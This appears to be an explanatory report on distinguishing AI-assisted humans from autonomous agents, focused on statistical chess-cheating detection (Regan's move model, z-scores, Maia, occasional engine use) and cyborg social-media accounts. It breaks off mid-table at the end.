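# Telling AI-assisted humans apart from autonomous AI agents

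## Who decides and who acts: humans, assisted humans and autonomous agents

Telling AI-assisted humans apart from autonomous AI agents is a problem in detecting cheating, fraud and automation. It arises in any monitored environment, such as a game site, exam platform or company network, where the operator records what participants do. An assisted human is a person who carries out actions that an AI has partly or wholly chosen. An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own actions without step-by-step human instruction. The two can produce the same moves, answers or posts but leave different traces, because a person carries out the actions in one case and software does in the other.

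Suppose that three accounts each win an online chess game with the same forty moves. The owner of the first account finds every move herself and clicks it on the board. The owner of the second runs a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves, on his phone and copies its choices onto the board with his mouse. Nobody is at the keyboard for the third account, where a script reads the position, takes the engine's recommendation and sends it to the site. An analyst who sees only the forty moves cannot tell the three games apart. Over many games, moves of engine quality would suggest that an engine was used, but they would not distinguish the second account from the third. Timing and pointer records could reveal the script, but in the other two games they would show a person using the mouse normally.

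### Four combinations

We therefore separate who chooses each move from how it is carried out. The decision source is what chooses an action, which can be a person, an AI or both. The execution channel is the means of carrying the action out, either a person's hands or software. Pairing a person or an AI as the source with either channel gives four combinations.

| | A person's hands carry out the action | Software carries out the action |
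|---|---|---|
| **A person chooses** | Unaided human: finds a move and clicks it | Directed agent: makes the move its user has named |
| **An AI chooses** | Assisted human: clicks the move an engine recommends | Autonomous agent: picks a move and sends it to the site |

The table adds a case missing from the chess example: the directed agent, an AI system that carries out actions a person has chosen or prompted one by one. Mixed control is any arrangement in which both a person and an AI shape the actions, so it includes assisted humans and directed agents. This report uses the four-way scheme to organize the evidence. It is not an established taxonomy, and researchers in different fields use their own labels.

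*A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) describes a laboratory version of the assisted human from social psychology, the "echoborg", a person who repeats aloud, in real time, words chosen by a chatbot. In one study, participants took part in a Turing test, in which a judge converses with an unknown partner and decides whether it is human. Some met the chatbot through a text window and others through an echoborg. According to *How to build an echoborg* (London School of Economics, 2015), the chatbot was no more likely to pass when a person spoke its words, though judges rated it as more human-like. Judges could probably recognize chatbots of that period by their words, even when a person spoke them. Current language models are much harder to recognize this way.

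*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice in political campaigning called "cyborg propaganda", in which a central hub sends supporters AI-written messages, each fitted to the recipient's background and tone, and the supporters post them from their own verified accounts. One commercial platform of this kind, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The people who post need not automate anything themselves. The paper also uses a two-by-two grid, but its axes are whether the account's identity is authentic and whether its messages are self-authored or centrally generated. That grid places a paid troll who types his own posts under a false name far from a grassroots activist, whereas the grid of decision source and execution channel above classes both as unaided humans, because each writes and posts by hand.

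*Social Bots* (2017), which included an experiment with 30 bots on Twitter, argued that it was cheapest to automate a bot's behaviour and have people steer its content and conversation. This arrangement is close to a directed agent. Text generation has since become so cheap that campaigns can do the reverse, automating the writing and recruiting people to post it. They use people partly because real people's accounts are harder for platforms to ban.

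### Control that changes hands

Few real sessions stay in one cell of the table. Aimbots, which are cheating tools for online shooting games, split control of a single action. The player moves and decides when to fire, while the program selects a target and aims the weapon. Yan (2009) noted in *Bot, Cyborg and Automated Turing Test* that advanced aimbots also switch themselves on and off or miss on purpose. Bots for online role-playing games follow scripts for long stretches, and some let the player interrupt with instructions at any time.

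*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It sets out five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its running example is an agent that shares a user's computer and researches the economic impact of generative AI. At the second level, the user and the agent split the plan between them, and the user can take over the agent's work at any moment, for instance when it gets stuck in a search loop. A log of that session would contain stretches of both human and software input. At the third level, the user may be unable to take over, and can only pause the agent, comment and ask for changes. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its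 user before every step, so skilful output is poor evidence that an agent worked alone.

Other scales divide the range differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out five steps from AI as a tool to a fully autonomous agent, and notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) distinguishes systems by who has final authority over decisions. In an "AI-in-the-loop" system, a person decides with the AI's advice. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, the AI decides and acts, and people intervene selectively. In a hybrid mode between the two, agents make most routine decisions and people handle exceptions and high-risk cases. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applied a five-step scale of human agency to 250,000 conversations, from tasks the AI handles alone to tasks that need continuous human involvement.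 It also needed a separate option for conversations that give no basis for a judgement.

A single setting can move a session along this range. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that its coding agent would, on most plans, stop asking users to approve each action. An automated check reviews the actions instead, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. Many users had already been letting the agent act without approving each action. According to Anthropic's research, reported in the newsletter Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. The four classes are best read as points on a range, and a finding about who was in control needs to specify which actions it covers.

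### The "cyborg" account

Security researchers encountered systems controlled by both humans and bots well before language models, and called them "cyborgs". Yan presented the idea at a workshop in 2006, and the paper was published in 2009. It discussed CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Solving one shows that a human is available somewhere behind the computer, but a cheater using a bot can always get a human to solve it. Yan therefore posed a separate problem, "telling humans and cyborgs apart", where a cyborg is either a human assisted by bots or a bot assisted by humans.

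In *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2010) took up Yan's idea and defined a cyborg as a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", the definition that later work most often repeats. They collected more than 500,000 Twitter accounts and labelled samples of them by hand, usually after reading 60 or more tweets per account. They labelled an account human if its content was original and specific, bot if it showed spam, duplicated tweets and heavy automation, and cyborg if it showed evidence of both. In their typical cyborg account, a person tweets now and then while a desktop program posts headlines from a news feed. Each post has one author, so the mixture appears only over time. The labellers might have seen no automation in the account of someone who copied a machine's words into Twitter by hand.

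Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, complained that nobody had said how much automation turns a human into a cyborg, or how much human intervention turns a bot into one. They asked whether a person who schedules tweets with TweetDeck, a popular desktop client, counts as a cyborg, and how to classify a BBC account that tweets automatically under occasional human oversight. Data from 2010 support their doubt about TweetDeck, which was the second most common posting tool among the accounts that Chu and colleagues had labelled human and was also among the top ten for both bots and cyborgs.

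In *Cyborgs for strategic communication on social media* (2024), Ng, Robertson and Carley defined cyborgs numerically. They ran a bot detector repeatedly over the same accounts and treated an account as a bot whenever its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.70. A cyborg was an account that flipped between "bot" and "human" at least three times, with large changes in score at the flips. Among accounts active throughout the collection period, 15.85% met this definition in a set of tweets about the coronavirus and 21.36% in a set about the 2020 US elections. Other researchers can repeat this procedure, which makes it better than personal judgement, but it relies on the detector's output and so has the same blind spots. Supporters who post AI-written messages through the ordinary Twitter app could score as human every time and never count as cyborgs. Kunst and colleagues avoid this problem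 by defining cyborg propaganda by the hub that issues the messages, whatever the individual accounts look like. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) still uses the term more loosely, for accounts that people sometimes control and that at other times operate as bots.

### Measuring a detector

Chu and colleagues tested their 2010 Twitter classifier on 1,000 humans, 1,000 bots and 1,000 cyborgs. It classed no human as a bot and no bot as a human, so every error involved cyborgs. It classed 51 humans as cyborgs, and it recognized 828 of the cyborgs, taking 98 for humans and 74 for bots. Chu and colleagues observed that a strict policy could count cyborgs as bots and a loose one could count them as humans.

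The **false-positive rate** is the share of innocent cases that a detector flags. If being a cyborg were against the rules, the 51 humans flagged out of 1,000 would give a false-positive rate of 5.1%.

The **base rate** is the share of all cases in which the suspected conduct occurs, and it determines how much a flag is worth. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, the guilty share of flagged cases is

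*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If 100 of 10,000 chess players use an engine, a detector that flags 82.8% of engine users and 5.1% of honest players will flag about 83 engine users and about 505 honest players. Only 14% of the flagged players will be engine users. If half of the players used an engine, that figure would be about 94%. Test sets with equal numbers of each class, like the one from 2010, can therefore make a detector look far more reliable than it would be in use.

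A **z-score** is the number of standard deviations between an observed result and the expected one. Suppose honest players of a certain strength choose the engine's top-ranked move in half of all positions. Over 100 independent positions, the expected number of matches is 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A player with 60 matches has a z-score of (60 − 50)/5 = 2. About one honest player in 40 scores 2 or more by chance, so a site that screens 10,000 honest players should expect about 250 such scores.

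The **AUC** (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two guilty players score 0.9 and 0.6 and two innocent players score 0.7 and 0.2, the guilty player scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but does not predict how many accusations will be wrong. It does depend on which guilty cases the testers included. A detector of automated input can have an AUC near 1 against autonomous agents but near 0.5 against assisted humans, because they enter their input by hand.

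### Use, control and permission

Disputes over AI use often mix three questions: whether AI was used, who controlled the action, and whether that was allowed. Even a perfect detector would not settle all three. Chess players legitimately use engines to train and prepare before matches (Los Angeles Times, 2022, *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play*), while cheats use the same engines during games. Proof that a player studied an opening with an engine last week shows that AI was used, but it is not evidence of cheating. Who controlled the action matters for responsibility as well as for detection, since an agent's user may have ordered each action or none of them.

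Whether automation is allowed depends on each platform's rules. Operators of online role-playing games usually forbid bots, whereas Twitter in 2010 treated automated feeds as normal use. Gorwa and Guilbeault similarly distinguish how a bot works, what it can do and what people use it for, and they argue that any policy on automation requires a judgement about which uses are acceptable. As an example of what happens without that judgement, they cite ImpostorBuster, a Twitter bot built to combat antisemitism. Twitter took it down, apparently through an automatic process that users triggered by flagging the account, and without regard to the bot's purpose.

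## Comparing chess moves with what a player of that strength would find

Moves as good as an engine's suggest that an engine chose them, but an unaided player will find some of them too. An analyst therefore has to know how often a player of that strength would choose them without help.

Analysts start with two measures. An engine match is a move that is also the engine's first choice. Centipawn loss is how much worse a move is than the engine's best move, measured in hundredths of a pawn. If the best move would leave a player half a pawn ahead and she plays one that leaves the game level, her centipawn loss is 50.

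### Why counting engine matches is not enough

Many matches between a player's moves and an engine's are not evidence that the player used the engine. As *The problem of catching chess cheaters* (2014) points out, a player in check may have only one legal move, and a weak player will find it as surely as a strong one. In a winning position, several moves may be about equally good, and then a match depends on which of them the engine happens to list first.

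Match rates also vary surprisingly little with strength. Chess players have Elo ratings, calculated from their results, in which a 200-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 75%. A good club player is rated about 1600, a master 2200 and a world championship contender 2800. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) gives an expected match rate with the engine Stockfish 16 of 39% for a player rated 1400 and 61% for one rated 2800. If a fifth of positions have an obvious best move that both players find, their match rates on the rest are just under 25% and just over 50%. A player who matches the engine 60% of the time may therefore be a grandmaster playing honestly or a club player getting moves from an engine on a phone.

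Memorized openings also add matches with engine moves. Players learn long sequences of opening moves, often from engine analysis, and can repeat them without help during the game. Analysts usually discard about the first eight moves, but preparation can go much deeper.

Accusers can also inflate the number of matches without meaning to. An engine's top move changes as it searches, especially in the first moments, and an accuser may count a match if the player's move was on top at any point. An accuser may also look back over the game, notice a run of matches, and count only that run. Regan's screening procedure avoids both errors by running the engine the same way every time and, by default, counting all moves from turn 9 to turn 60.

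Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015), in *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*, looked for honest games that a detector could easily mistake for cheating. *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), a chess blogger's summary of the paper, describes the search. The researchers took 70,000 games played up to 1950 and 50,000 from 1950 to 2005, and used a database of seven million games to remove opening moves that someone had played before. They then analyzed the games with Stockfish 3 to a depth of 8 plies (a ply is one player's turn). They re-examined the most suspicious games at greater depths until 250 remained, which they searched to 22 plies.

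In one of these games, played in 1857, Paul Morphy made ten new moves that all agreed with the engine. In another, played in New York in 1889, Max Weiss made 26 such moves in a row and won. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro also found that a game's measured similarity to an engine changes with the depth of the search, and can change between identical runs if the engine divides its work among several processor threads.

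Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that there was a serious risk of many false positives, and that the moves of a single game are generally unsafe as prima facie evidence of cheating. Because they searched for extreme cases, their examples show that perfect honest games exist but do not give the false-positive rate for ordinary players. Their warning also applies mainly to single games, and a test that pools many games can do better if it uses a realistic estimate of what the player would find in each position.

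### Predicting each move

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master, developed the best-known method for setting that expectation. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) presents its core, a model of how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each legal move. The model's only inputs are the player's skill and the engine's evaluations of the available moves, so it has no information about the pieces or the board.

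To begin the calculation, an engine evaluates the legal moves to a fixed depth. In 2011 the engine was Rybka 3, which evaluated up to 50 moves per position at depth 13. The moves, from best to worst, are *m*₀, *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on.

Each move then gets a number δᵢ for how far it falls short of the best one. This is roughly its centipawn loss, expressed in pawns and adjusted for how far ahead either side is. From more than 150,000 games, Regan and Haworth found that players make larger errors when one side is well ahead, so they shrank differences in lopsided positions. On their logarithmic scale, a move that turns a level game into a one-pawn deficit has δ = ln 2, or about 0.69. A move that reduces a three-pawn lead to two pawns is also a one-pawn loss, but its δ is only ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

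Two skill parameters convert these shortfalls into a weight for each move:

*y*ᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ / *s*)ᶜ)

The sensitivity parameter *s* reflects how well a player notices small differences in value, and the consistency exponent *c* governs how reliably the player avoids clearly inferior moves. A lower *s* or a higher *c* means a stronger player. The best move has δ = 0, so its weight is 1.

The last step turns the weights into probabilities:

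*p*ᵢ = *p*₀^(1/*y*ᵢ), with all the *p*ᵢ adding up to 1.

Here *p*₀ is the probability of the best move. Worse moves get lower probabilities because their exponents are higher, and raising a probability below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. A computer finds the one value of *p*₀ that makes the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1. If five moves are equally good and the rest are terrible, each of the five gets a probability of about 20%, and even a perfect player would match the engine's first choice in only about one in five such positions.

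The table applies the 2011 equations to an example position with three legal moves, using the parameters that Regan and Haworth fitted for players rated 2700 (*s* = 0.080, *c* = 0.513) and 1600 (*s* = 0.168, *c* = 0.436).

| Move | Shortfall δ | Probability at 2700 | Probability at 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 68% | 60% |
| Slightly worse | 0.10 | 31% | 32% |
| Clearly worse | 0.50 | 1% | 8% |

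The stronger player is only a little more likely to find the best move but much less likely to choose the bad one. Multiplying each move's shortfall by the probability of playing it gives an expected loss of about 0.035 for the 2700 player and 0.071 for the 1600 player. In this position, centipawn loss separates the two players better than how often they match the engine's top move.

The same pattern appears in real games. Regan and Haworth took tournament games between players who were both rated close to a milestone such as 2700 or 1600. They left out the first eight turns, repeated positions and positions where one side led by more than three pawns. They then fitted *s* and *c* to how often players chose the best move, the second-best and so on. For 2006–2009, they reported a predicted match rate of 56.2% at 2700, against an actual rate of 56.3%. At 1600, the predicted rate was 44.0% and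 the actual rate was 42.9%. The average scaled loss fell from 0.137 at 1600 to 0.056 at 2700.

Centipawn loss is also harder to disguise than match rate. A cheater who sometimes plays the engine's second or third choice lowers his match rate, but if those moves are nearly as good, his average loss barely changes. But an honest player can also have a low average loss after a run of simple positions, so the model compares the actual loss with the loss it predicts for the positions the player faced.

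Regan has since extended the model. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, described training it on in-person games from 2010 to 2019 by players rated 1025 to 2825. A third parameter, *h*, covers moves that look good at first but turn out worse on deeper search. According to Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, accounting for such moves lets the model predict that a player will prefer an inferior move to the best one in about 15% of positions. In the same lecture, Regan defends the unusual step of raising *p*₀ to a power. A simpler version, which multiplies *p*₀ by a factor for each move, grossly underestimates how often people play the second- and third-best moves.

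### From probabilities to a z-score

To test a player, the analyst takes the parameters for that player's rating and calculates the probability of an engine match in every position. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of matches. In the notation of Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, *r*ᵢ is the predicted probability of a match in position *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the player matched the engine and 0 otherwise. The z-score is then

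*z* = (Σ*m*ᵢ − Σ*r*ᵢ) / √(Σ*r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)).

Suppose a player rated 2100 has a predicted probability of 0.5 of matching the engine's move in each of 200 positions. The expected number of matches is 100, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. If the player made 130 matches, z = (130 − 100)/7.07 = 4.24. An honest player who fitted the model would get a z that high in about one of every 90,000 such samples. A person who copied all 200 moves from the same engine and a bot that played those moves would both have a z of about 14.

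In real games the probabilities differ from position to position. Suppose 40 of the 200 positions had forced moves, with a match probability of 1, and the other 160 had a probability of 0.375. The expected total is still 100, but all of the variance and all of the evidence come from the 160 positions where the player had a real choice. The standard deviation drops to 6.12, and the same 130 matches give z = 4.90.

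The formula treats moves as independent, although one plan often determines several moves in a row. Regan therefore enlarges the standard deviation, using corrections from millions of randomized trials on the training games. A 10% correction would lower the score of 4.24 to 3.86. He also calculates z-scores for the scaled centipawn loss and for a match count that accepts any move equal in value to the engine's first choice. About 8–10% of positions have more than one best move.

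Regan requires such a test to be safe, meaning that honest players' scores follow the bell curve, and sensitive, meaning that cheats score high enough to stand out. He checks safety with "Frankenstein players", artificial records assembled at random from training data. These trials are good evidence that the test seldom flags honest players when their ratings are accurate. They do not measure how many cheats it misses, and Regan concedes in his slides that sensitivity could improve. The sum in the formula also discards which positions produced the matches. Turk and Polson show that a player who found the engine's move in the hard positions and missed it in the easy ones would get the same z-score as one who did the reverse. This matters most for someone who consults an engine only occasionally.

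### When the rating is wrong

The z-score depends heavily on the estimate of the player's strength. In Regan's 2025 figures, the expected match rate rises by about 11 percentage points between ratings of 2100 and 2800, or roughly 1.6 percentage points per 100 rating points. The table shows the recalculated z-score for 130 matches in 200 positions, assuming that the player was really stronger than 2100.

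| True strength | Match probability | Expected matches | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2100, as rated | 0.50 | 100 | 7.07 | 4.24 |
| About 2400 | 0.55 | 110 | 7.04 | 2.84 |
| 2800 | 0.61 | 122 | 6.90 | 1.16 |

If a player's true strength is 2400, the probability of this result is about 1 in 440 instead of 1 in 90,000. That is still unusual, but a large tournament circuit will produce many such results by chance.

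Underestimates this large can realistically occur with young players, who can improve faster than their ratings. The pandemic made the problem worse because official ratings stood still while children kept studying and playing online. Regan said that estimating young players' true strength had been his main scientific role since the pandemic. He used a rough formula to project their growth, and revised it in October 2022 to limit the projections above 2000. The choice of formula can affect whether a junior looks suspicious, so the evidence shown to the player should include it.

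Unusually clear-cut positions can cause the same error. If the player in the example had faced positions with an average match probability of 0.58, the expected number of matches would be 116 and the score about 2. Regan wrote in 2025 that this is the most common result of applying his full model to a player flagged by a simpler screening test.

### The Intrinsic Performance Rating

The same model that predicts moves from a rating can also estimate a rating from moves. The analyst finds the parameters that best fit the moves and looks up the corresponding rating, called the Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR). Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, described its purpose as judging skill by the quality of decisions instead of the outcomes of contests. One advantage is a larger sample, since a professional who plays 50 games in a year has only 50 results, but those games contain well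 over a thousand decisions.

An IPR is easier to understand than a z-score, but it can be imprecise. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at a tournament in Montreal in 1979, each with 12 points from 18 games. Karpov's official rating was 2705 and Tal's was 2615. Regan calculated an IPR of 2625 for Karpov, with a margin of error of 155 points, and 2730 for Tal, with a margin of 185. Those ranges overlap too much to show who played better, even over 18 games. The fitted parameters suggest that Karpov was better at perceiving small advantages and Tal at avoiding large errors.

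An IPR also depends on which moves are analysed. Regan (2026), in *Doing Science Faithfully*, analysed players rated 2000 to 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship. Their IPR was 3235, far above any human rating, on moves they made within ten seconds, and 1410 on moves that took them at least 15 minutes. Memorized openings explain little of the high figure, because starting the count at turn 16 instead of turn 9 lowered it only to 3220. More likely, people move quickly when the best move is easy to see. An accuser could therefore make an honest expert look like a machine by selecting a few strong sequences from the expert's games.

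Even over complete games, an IPR can favour cautious players. Regan has noted that it may overweight accuracy and underweight creating problems for the opponent. A player who seeks quiet positions can get a high IPR without finding any difficult moves.

### Models that learn from human games

Players of equal strength can choose different kinds of moves. In 2012, at an event for Alan Turing's centenary, the former world champion Garry Kasparov looked at five games by human masters rated around 2200 and five by engines weakened to the same level. According to Regan, Kasparov told the two groups apart. He had information that Regan's model lacks. The model treats two moves of equal value alike, even if one is a natural recapture and the other is a retreat that few people would consider.

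Neural networks can learn such differences from the board itself. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson, 2020) introduced the best-known example, Maia. It predicts the move a person would play, whereas ordinary engines look for the best move. The researchers trained nine versions on games from the website Lichess, each on players in a different rating band from 1100 to 1900. On games held back from training, excluding opening moves and moves made with little time on the clock, the versions predicted about half of the human moves, more than conventional engines did. Each version did best on players near its own rating band. Maia-2, from 2024, replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input.

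Maia could supply the probabilities in a cheating test. Suppose it predicts that a player rated 1500 has a 5% chance of playing the engine's top move, while someone copying the engine would play it 90% of the time. Seeing that move multiplies the odds of copying, relative to honest play, by 18. If the top move is an obvious recapture to which Maia gives a 95% chance, a match barely changes the odds. Regan's method uses the same principle, but Maia models in more detail which moves people find natural.

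Maia's accuracy measures how often it predicts the move a person actually played, so it is not an error rate for detecting cheats. Honest players make moves that Maia did not predict about half the time. A cheating test built on Maia would need its own trials with honest and assisted players. It would also need an adjustment for slow tournament games, because Maia was trained on online games.

Other networks learn to identify players directly. McIlroy-Young and colleagues reported in 2021 that one such network, given 100 of a player's games, could pick that player out of thousands of candidates with 98% accuracy. The test measured only identification, and every candidate was a known player. The result suggests that an account's recent games could be compared with its owner's earlier games, not just with typical play at that rating. A change in style could still have an innocent cause, such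 as a new coach or new openings.

*On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* groups learning-based methods with other behavioural approaches to detection, alongside engine comparison and statistical models like Regan's.

 That survey of methods, in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026), also repeats the warning about relying on engine agreement alone.

Lichess has published the code of one such classifier, Irwin, a neural network that learns patterns of cheating and helps moderators assess suspected players. Such networks need labelled examples, which usually come from accounts that a site has banned or cleared. A low error rate on those labels means that the network's results match the site's past decisions. It doesn't measure how many cheats the moderators missed, and if they wrongly banned a certain kind of player, the network may learn to flag similar players.

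Regan has deliberately kept his model simple. In a 2022 talk, *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, he said he had accepted lower sensitivity and predictive power to keep the model explainable and robust, and he described neural methods as brittle. An accused player can check each step from the engine's evaluations to the z-score, which is much harder with a neural network's output. However, the simple model will miss some cheats that a network might catch.

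### What FIDE and Chess.com say they use

FIDE, the International Chess Federation, uses a two-stage procedure of screening followed by a full test. According to Regan's account from April 2025, the regulations require both stages but do not require his formulas or software. Oxera's *Computer move?*, an article by an economics consultancy, more loosely calls his system FIDE's detection method. FIDE's *Kenneth Regan* (2025), a profile on one of its event websites, does list him as a member of its Fair Play Commission.

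The screening stage measures engine matches and centipawn loss and converts them to a scale on which 50 is normal for the player's rating and 5 points are one standard deviation. With fast enough computers, it can cover a whole tournament within an hour of the games finishing. But it relies on broad averages and does not adjust for how difficult each player's positions were. In 2023 it gave a score of 75, five standard deviations above normal, to a player rated in the 1400s who had scored only 4 points from 9 games.

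The full test applies the move-by-move model and takes hours of computing per game. Regan insists that only this stage can support a statistical judgement. He has also resisted technology that would give tournaments full results on demand, to prevent a rush to judgement. In April 2026 he still described an automated screening stage that is "not for judgment" and a full test that a person must operate.

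Chess.com, the largest chess website, has disclosed much less. In a 2022 statement quoted in the University of Oxford's *Chess how to spot a potential cheat*, the company said its system centers on a statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to choose an engine's top-ranked moves. The model also checks whether a player has surpassed the confirmed clean play of some of the greatest players in history. Chess.com said it could not reveal all the data and metrics it uses, for legal and practical reasons. The statement gives no equation, threshold or false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot test the system as they can test Regan's published model.

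## Detecting a player who consults an engine only now and then

Regan's z-score adds up the matches over all of a player's moves, so it works best against someone who copies most moves from an engine. A player can also use selective assistance, taking AI advice on only a few chosen actions, such as by checking an engine two or three times in a game. This leaves an analyst very few engine moves to find, but it can still change who wins.

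### How much a few engine moves are worth

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help* (Keren, 2026) measured the benefit in games between engines. Both players were copies of Stockfish set to an Elo rating of 1500, slightly below a good club player. A third copy, at its maximum setting of 3190, could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own. Keren averaged each result over a million games, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

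| Help that White received | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One well-chosen move | 0.705 |
| Two well-chosen moves | 0.822 |

By the standard Elo formula, one well-chosen move was worth about 140 rating points and two were worth about 255. Five random moves were worth only about 50, presumably because most positions do not decide the game. When Keren allowed three interventions, only 44% of the games used all three, since White was often winning before the third.

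No humans took part in these games, and people make worse use of an advantage than engines do. Keren compared the engines with players rated 1500 to 1520 on Lichess. From positions at move 30 where White's expected score was 0.75, the engines averaged 0.81 and the humans 0.64. The average gap across such comparisons was about 0.08, so Keren estimates that a person given one well-chosen move would score about 0.63, which is still worth roughly 85 rating points.

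The estimate assumes that people who cheat play their other moves as well as usual, and they may not. In *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, von Hippel describes an online tournament he ran with David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist. Eight players rated between 1700 and 2300 played 56 games. Before each round, the organizers assigned some of them to cheat, then sent them Stockfish's top suggestions at moments that seemed critical. Cheats lost prize money if their opponents correctly reported them, so they sometimes ignored the advice. Smerdon later said that the cheats had played worse than usual on their own moves because they were distracted and felt a bit guilty. PedroPinhata reports this in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, along with Smerdon's caveat that cheats may improve with practice.

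Stronger players also saw limited value in occasional help. In *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)*, Laiz Ibáñez and Sánchez García divided 24 Spanish players rated 2100 to 2500 into three groups. Those with unlimited use of an engine won every game but one, which they drew. Those with three consultations per game said the help was useful but gave them no sizable advantage. The study was small and preliminary, these views were only the players' impressions, and the players expected to do better with practice.

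The players with three consultations generally found the engine's evaluation of the position more useful than its recommended move, which could be confusing without the moves meant to follow it. This makes detection even harder, because a player who learns only that he has a winning position, and then works out why, has received real help without necessarily playing a move he could not have found himself.

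### Why rare help is hard to see

People who review games for occasional engine use do little better than chance. In an online survey by Smerdon and von Hippel, each respondent judged seven games from the researchers' tournament, using evaluation graphs and thinking times. More than 4,000 people with verified ratings took part, and PedroPinhata gives their average success rate as about 54%. Among those who had played for more than ten years, it was only 58%. In the tournament itself, 69% of the players' accusations were correct. Players' suspicion was affected by their own blunders, but not by how many engine moves their opponent had played.

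Statistical tests struggle for a different reason: occasional help leaves little evidence. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) acknowledges that clever cheats who consult an AI only occasionally may be impossible to detect by comparing their moves with the AI's. A short calculation shows how quickly the evidence shrinks as help becomes rarer.

Let λ be the share of moves on which a player uses the engine. Suppose that honest moves match the engine's first choice 50% of the time and assisted moves match it 90% of the time. The player's overall match rate is then

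0.5(1 − λ) + 0.9λ = 0.5 + 0.4λ.

Over *n* moves, the expected number of extra matches is 0.4λ*n*. An honest player's count has a standard deviation of √(*n* × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5√*n*. The expected z-score is the first quantity divided by the second:

*z* = 0.4λ*n* / 0.5√*n* = 0.8λ√*n*.

An analyst needs *n* = 25/λ² moves to expect a z-score of 4, where λ is the share of assisted moves. Halving that share quadruples the number of moves required.

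| Share of moves assisted | Moves needed | Games of 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | less than 1 |
| 50% | 100 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 400 | 10 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 63 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 250 |
| 2.5% | 40,000 | 1,000 |

The last two rows correspond to two and one assisted moves per game, respectively. A professional who plays 50 games a year would need five years to produce 250 games and 20 years to produce 1,000. About half of such cheats would still score below 4, because 4 is the expected z-score. According to *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, Regan's correction for dependent moves lowers z-scores by 10–15%. At 10% assistance, this would raise the requirement from 2,500 moves to about 3,100–3,500.

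Collecting more games reduces random error but does not correct errors in the player's rating, which become easier to mistake for cheating as the sample grows. At 10% assistance, the engine raises the match rate by only 4 percentage points. An honest player who is underrated by 250 points would show the same excess, going by Regan's figure of roughly 1.6 percentage points per 100 rating points. After 2,500 moves, both players would have an expected z-score of 4.

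Regan himself is more optimistic. He told Time magazine in 2022 that he could generally catch someone who cheated three times per game over nine games, although a player who cheated once or twice per game might escape. Three assisted moves in a 40-move game is 7.5%, and over nine games, or 360 moves, the formula gives an expected z-score of only 1.1.

Part of the difference probably comes from which moves the cheat asks about. The calculation treats them as average moves, but a sensible cheat consults the engine when he is likely to go wrong. If he would find the engine's move only 10% of the time in those positions, each consultation adds 0.8 expected matches instead of 0.4, and the expected z-score doubles to 2.3. Using Regan's measure of centipawn loss may raise the z-score further, since errors in critical positions tend to be larger. An analyst can therefore learn more by checking where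 the good moves occurred as well as counting them.

### Measuring whether accuracy follows difficulty

Honest players usually make more mistakes in difficult positions, but someone who consults an engine when the game becomes complicated may be unusually accurate there. Turk and Polson built a detector based on this difference.

They represent each game by four series of numbers: the difficulty of each position, the quality of the player's move, the running count of engine matches, and the move number. They measure difficulty by how widely the engine's evaluations of the leading moves differ, and quality by centipawn loss with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. For each of the six pairs of series, they calculate a "signed area", also called a Lévy area, which shows whether one series tends to rise before the other.

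The most important of these pairs difficulty, *c*, with quality, *q*:

*A* = ½ Σ (*c*ₜ₋₁*q*ₜ − *c*ₜ*q*ₜ₋₁).

The first product is large when an accurate move comes just after a difficult position. The formula subtracts the second product, which is large when an accurate move comes just before a difficult position. The table shows a series of six moves, with 1 for a difficult position or an accurate move and 0 otherwise.

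| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
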